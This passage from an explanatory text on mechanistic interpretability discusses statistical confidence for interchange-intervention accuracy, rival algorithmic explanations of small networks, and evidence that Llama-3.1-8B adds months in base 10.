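Control tasks address this by keeping the trained network and changing the goal of the search. Arora and colleagues applied this idea to interventions along a single direction in the residual stream of Pythia models. For each task, they used 400 training pairs to find directions with several methods, including DAS and linear probes, and tested the directions on 100 other pairs. They scored each direction by the log odds-ratio, the amount by which a swap raises the log-odds of the source's next word over the base's. A score of 3.4 means the swap multiplies the odds by about 30. They also measured how well each method could make the model follow an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs, and adjusted for this to get a second score, called selectivity.

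| Model size | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has a much larger effect at every size, but the probes are more selective from 160M upward. This fits how the two methods learn. DAS searches for any direction that produces the wanted output, even when that output is arbitrary, while a probe is trained only to separate the inputs, without using the model's behaviour after a swap. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because Arora and colleagues report the better of two probes for models above 70M, the same models for which the probes are more selective.

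A large effect from DAS is therefore weak evidence until we know how large an effect the same search produces for an arbitrary behaviour. The nine variants of the carry algorithm were in effect a control task of this kind.

### How many interventions a score rests on

IIA is an average over a sample of interventions. Sutter and colleagues used 10,000 test interventions on their small networks, Arora and colleagues 100 pairs per task, and Dalton 64. Eight successes out of 64 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 6 and 23 percent. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that papers typically report IIA as a single number.

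Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the quantity to be estimated as the average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the experimenter fixes the number of interventions n in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains the true average with probability at least 1 − δ:

observed score ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

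Suppose a frozen map is right on 180 of 200 held-out pairs, an IIA of 90 percent. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69 / 400) = 0.096, so the 95 percent interval for the true IIA runs from 80.4 to 99.6 percent. This interval is wide because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1. Since each swap is either right or wrong, one can instead use the exact binomial interval, which runs from 85.0 to 93.8 percent.

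Both intervals assume that the experimenter didn't use these 200 pairs to choose the map. Suppose instead that they scored 32 layers on these pairs and reported the best. If the true IIA were 85 percent in every layer and the sampling errors were independent, the best layer would score about 90 percent on average. Because the layers share the same pairs, their errors are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation but seldom removes it.

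The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, here 0.05 / 32 = 0.0016. The Hoeffding margin becomes √(7.15 / 400) = 0.134. The correction holds whether or not the errors are independent.

| Interval for 180 correct out of 200 | One layer, chosen beforehand | Best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 85.0–93.8% | 81.6–95.5% |
| Hoeffding | 80.4–99.6% | 76.6–100% |
| Hoeffding, valid at any stopping time | 70.8–100% | 68.6–100% |

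A Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, but DAS chooses its subspace from a continuum, so dividing δ cannot correct for training the map on the test pairs. The simplest way to correct for selecting both the layer and the subspace is to choose them on one set of pairs, freeze them, and score the result on 200 new pairs. The intervals for a single layer then apply.

It also helps to put a baseline through the same selection as the method being tested. *CausalGym* scores each layer by the best of several positions in the sentence, measured on the test pairs. Random directions scored the same way reach 0.05 or less, so choosing the best position can't create a large effect where none exists, although it may exaggerate a real one.

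### Stopping early

An experimenter who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good has many chances to be lucky. Asiaee's anytime-valid intervals stay correct however often one looks. The simplest version gives each n its own share of the error probability,

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and uses δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula. The shares add up to δ over all n, so the probability that any of the intervals ever misses the true value is at most δ. For 200 pairs, the margin doubles from 0.096 to 0.192, as the last row of the table shows.

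A second version is usually much tighter. For each candidate value m of the true IIA, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each swap before seeing its result. The capital after n swaps is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where Y is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true value, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Any m for which it does reach 20 drops out of the 95 percent interval. Suppose every swap matches and the gambler bets 0.5 against m = 0.9. Each match multiplies the capital by 1.05, so 62 matches in a row are enough to rule out an IIA of 90 percent.

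Asiaee tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The simplified model was the same network with half of one layer's 512 units removed. The two networks agreed 99 percent of the time when each remaining unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped. The betting method needed 64 interventions to establish agreement of at least 90 percent, and the Hoeffding version needed 1,141. A similar method lets the experimenter sample suspected failures more often and then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original distribution. In this test, it needed 131 interventions instead of 64.

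When each unit had a 50 percent chance of being swapped, agreement between the same two networks fell to 69 percent. Each figure is correct for the distribution of interventions used to measure it. Likewise, a narrow interval for new pairs of familiar names does not apply to unfamiliar ones. The formulas also assume independent draws. Fifteen prompts give 225 pairs of base and source, but those pairs contain much less information than 225 independent ones.

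All of these intervals treat the map as fixed, so they leave out the randomness of the search. Measuring that variation requires repeating the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* trained five maps with different seeds for each combination of loss and group of classes. Sutter and colleagues ran ten seeds for the equality task and plotted the best score, the mean and the mean's 95 percent interval. The best score indicates what the family of maps can achieve, while the mean is closer to what another researcher should expect from a single run.

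## When several algorithms fit the same network

A match that holds up on new inputs and against untrained networks can still leave open which algorithm the network runs, because a rival algorithm might have passed the same tests. If both algorithms predict an IIA of 100 percent, observing 100 percent gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so the result may rule out chance but gives no reason to prefer either algorithm.

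### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how common such ties are. They trained networks small enough for a computer to enumerate many of the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first strategy, the researchers look for a part of the network that can do the task alone. They delete everything outside a candidate circuit and keep the circuit if it still gets every answer right. They then try to label each remaining unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that a threshold on the unit's activation gives the gate's value. In the algorithm-first strategy, which includes DAS, they start from a formula for XOR and look for units that match the formula's inner gates with perfect IIA.

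Both strategies found many explanations. In the main example, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543. The researchers tried only two formulas with the algorithm-first strategy, but both matched the network perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations among networks with at least one rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

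These results don't depend on Theorem 1 or on flexible maps. The searches used the most restrictive of the four families of map, which assigns variables to individual units or groups of units. Even an experimenter who allows no rotation may therefore find that several algorithms fit.

The totals overstate the disagreement, though. The circuit-first strategy doesn't use interchange interventions, so some of its labelled circuits might fail them. Some of the algorithm-first matches are also the same explanation in different notation. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found perfect mappings for 4 of the 56 formulas they enumerated. Two of the four are

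(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

NOT ( (a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b) ).

Both formulas map to the same two units. One unit records whether at least one input is 1, and the other records whether both are. The formulas differ only in which value is 1 and which is 0, so every intervention on one formula has a counterpart in the other with the same predicted output.

Two mappings of the same formula can differ more seriously. In this network, either the first or the third hidden unit can be treated as the one that records whether at least one input is 1. Since both mappings have a perfect IIA, changing either unit alone can change the output, so neither mapping covers everything relevant in the network. IIA doesn't reveal this because it tests only the units that a mapping uses. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction is stricter, since it must also account for the parts of the network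 that an explanation leaves out.

### Whether a network needs a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues think a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the network's behaviour. Understanding how the network works may require one, and they argue that current criteria can't guarantee it. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because a difference of one unit is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm. They also suggest that uniqueness may be unattainable. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

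Several explanations can also be true together because they differ in how much detail they give. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a learning algorithm with many versions. One version, Adam, specifies how the size of each update changes, and a particular implementation of Adam also specifies a learning rate. A program can fit all three descriptions. Similarly, a network that computes both equalities in the equality task also fits a coarser algorithm that stores only the first equality and computes the answer from it and the other two inputs. The two algorithms don't conflict because the coarser one makes no prediction about swapping the second equality.

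The level of detail needed can depend on the use. A researcher who wants to change BERT's answers about entailment can treat the coordinates that DAS found as a single entailment variable. But finding out what happens when only one word's identity changes requires the finer description, in which those coordinates hold the identities of two words.

Two explanations conflict when they predict different outputs for the same physical change to the network. If one researcher assigns a variable to the third unit and another assigns it to the first, both may be right about the effects of swapping their own unit's value. They disagree only if one also makes a claim that contradicts the other's, such as that the other's unit has no effect.

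### Finding an intervention that separates rivals

The equality task shows how to find such an intervention. Suppose a search has found a set of coordinates that affects the output, and researchers propose three accounts of what it stores:

- whether x1 = x2, as in the original circuit;
- whether x1 = x3, which later steps compare with whether x2 = x4;
- the value of x1 itself, which later steps compare with x2 before bringing in x3 and x4.

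All three algorithms give the same answer on every binary input. The second works because the correct answer for these inputs is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, regardless of how the bits are paired.

Let b1 to b4 be the base and s1 to s4 the source. With sums modulo 2, as before, the predicted outputs after copying the coordinates from the source are

- stores x1 = x2: 1 + s1 + s2 + b3 + b4
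- stores x1 = x3: 1 + s1 + s3 + b2 + b4
- stores x1: 1 + s1 + b2 + b3 + b4

The first and third predictions differ exactly when the source and base differ in x2. The second and third differ when the source and base differ in x3. The first and second differ when the source and base differ in exactly one of x2 and x3. The table uses (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and also shows the output of the hand-built network when its first two hidden units take their values from the source.

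| Source | Stores x1 = x2 | Stores x1 = x3 | Stores x1 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the swap used to introduce the circuit in the first section. The network passed that test, but it would also have passed if the coordinates had stored x1 = x3 or x1 alone. The result in the second row rules out both alternatives.

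Swaps cannot distinguish these three algorithms if the base and the source differ only in x1, however many the experimenter runs. Such swaps show that the coordinates respond to x1, but that would be true under all three.

New inputs can sometimes distinguish rival algorithms without any intervention. If the task also allows a third symbol, 2, the original circuit outputs 0 for (0, 0, 1, 2) because only the first pair matches. The algorithm that compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 outputs 1 because neither of its pairs matches. This test works only if the network can process the new symbol.

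Two algorithms can have similar overall IIA even when the network follows only one of them. Suppose they disagree on 5 percent of base and source pairs and the network follows one of them perfectly. The other still has an IIA of 95 percent, and only about 10 of 200 random pairs would distinguish them. It is better to compute both algorithms' predictions beforehand and report IIA separately on the pairs where they differ.

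Even then, researchers can still disagree about whether the second circuit for the equality task, with variables D1 and D2, is a rival to the original. The answer depends on whether relabeling its variables is allowed. Researchers therefore need to agree on which operations count as interventions before they look for a swap that distinguishes the two circuits.

### Does Llama add months in base 10?

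Feucht and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. They concluded that the model adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. The other hypothesis, that it moves six steps around its circle of months, was a natural one because small transformers trained on modular addition compute with circles.

They used DAS to look for the starting month, the offset and the answer at the last token of the question, and did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. For each task, they trained DAS on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested it on 512 others, using only questions that the model answers correctly. The table gives the best IIA at layer 18, with the number of dimensions in brackets. They swapped the start and the offset just before the layer's MLP, and the answer just after it.

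| Task | Start | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% (8) | 97.5% (8) | 85.2% (8) |
| Weekdays | 98.7% (8) | 98.5% (8) | 98.3% (8) |
| Hours | 94.0% (16) | 95.6% (14) | 94.3% (16) |
| Addition | 61.7% (16) | 63.8% (15) | 96.6% (16) |

Two of the scores for the start are slightly below the 95 percent stated in the study's main text. More importantly, the scores for months, weekdays and hours don't distinguish the circle from the sum, because both hypotheses need a start, an offset and an answer, and they predict the same month after every swap. The scores also depend on few distinct questions. The model correctly answers about 70 of the 98 weekday questions, so the test pairs mostly recombine questions from training. Feucht and colleagues also used the score on the test pairs to choose the number of dimensions.

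The transfers from months to addition are much better evidence. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so a model that had only moved around a circle of twelve should hold the same answer for both. When the researchers copied the state into a problem such as "6+8=", questions with the same answer but different sums led to different numbers. Even for questions the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transfer produced the right sum, here 30, in 63 percent of interventions. That result is hard to explain if the model had never added the numbers.

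Transfers in the other direction are weaker evidence. At their best, they produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40 percent of the time. This shows that the later layers can turn 14 into February, but not that they receive a 14 when the question is about months.

The model's mistakes are also modest evidence that it uses addition. It answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 55 percent when the sum is larger. If it moved around a circle instead, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. However, a model that had memorised common questions might show the same pattern.

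Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that compute the sum. They selected 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer 18 MLP, because their outputs lay mostly within the subspace that DAS had found for sums. The next table shows the effect of setting activations to zero. The figures for months cover offsets up to twelve.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons zeroed | All other neurons in the MLP zeroed |
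|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The tasks clearly share these neurons, but that alone doesn't show which algorithm the neurons carry out. Each neuron's activity repeats with a fixed period as the sum increases, which is more useful evidence. A period of 2 fits both hypotheses because 12 is even. Periods of 5 and 10 fit only the sum, because such neurons can respond differently to 3 and 15. The researchers found neurons with each of these periods, and others with periods of 20, 50 and 100.

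They also trained linear probes to read these periodic signals during ordinary addition, and used the probes' directions to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked on average, but they had to make the signals ten times larger than normal, and the results varied widely between questions. Such large changes probably create off-distribution states, so the steering adds less evidence than the transfers do.

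Weekdays fit less well than months. The transfers made sense only after the researchers assumed the model represents Monday as 5, a value they took from the results. For steering, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that this is messy and don't claim to know which numbers the model uses for the days. A single shift that fits many sums is still some evidence for addition, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

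Feucht and colleagues don't report running DAS on an untrained model or for an arbitrary variable, and they tested the neurons, but not the subspaces, on reworded questions. Copying the state for "six months after August" into a question about hours would also help distinguish the hypotheses without using an ordinary addition problem. If the state holds the sum, the model should answer 14:00, but if it holds only the position of February, the model might answer 02:00.

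The results leave open whether Llama has another way of answering. Without the 28 neurons, it still gets 37 percent of the month questions right, compared with 8 percent by chance. A signal with a period of 100 can also represent a two-digit sum directly, so "base-10 addition" doesn't mean adding column by column with a carry. The transfers make it very unlikely that this model answers these questions only by rotating around the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues leave the separate question of how the model converts 14 to February for later work.

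### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Comparing candidate algorithms can identify the right one only if someone has thought of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying the algorithm. If the networks do share one, an explanation of a small network might also apply to a large one, and an algorithm that fits only one of them becomes less plausible for both.

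The method first makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task, so that the algorithm should stay the same. It then measures how well a linear map can translate the hidden states of one network into those of another. In each round, the researchers check whether a variant of network A is closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B, and make the same check starting from B. If s is the number of times that a network is closer to its own kind over n rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

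1 − |s/n − 1|.

If networks A and B use the same algorithm, each check should be equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

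They then compared language models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their hidden states differ even if they used the same algorithm. A better test would use models from one family that solve the task in different ways.

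Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts arbitrary next words, the score was 0.48, slightly above the average within the sorting group. Although the method doesn't require researchers to name the algorithm, they must still locate it, because they need to know which parts of the network they can safely alter. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva used circuits that earlier researchers had found, but they had to find GPT-2's circuit for parts of speech themselves.

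### Taking hypotheses from established theory

Researchers can also narrow the set of candidate algorithms by drawing them from a theory that predates the experiment. Salhan and Voudouris propose using linguistics this way in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a poster at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop. They would treat linguistic rules as hypotheses about a model's internal variables and allow only alignment maps consistent with those rules.

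Salhan and Voudouris give the example of a rule for Turkish nasal sounds. The "n" in "sen" becomes "ŋ", the final sound in the English word "sing", before a "g" but not before a "d", so "sen+ge" becomes "seŋge" and "sen+de" becomes "sende". If a model has an internal variable for this rule, switching it off should produce "senge", and switching it on where the rule doesn't apply should produce "seŋde". The rule normally produces neither of these forms, and there is no obvious reason why a model that had merely memorised the correct forms would produce "senge" or "seŋde". Salhan and Voudouris present these as predictions and report no measurements.

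Fixing the hypothesis in advance limits how many algorithms an experimenter can try before reporting a match. It doesn't make the hypothesis true, since a network may solve a task in a way that no existing theory describes. The idea that Llama rotates around a circle of months also had good support from earlier work, and evidence against it came only from an intervention for which the two accounts predicted different results.
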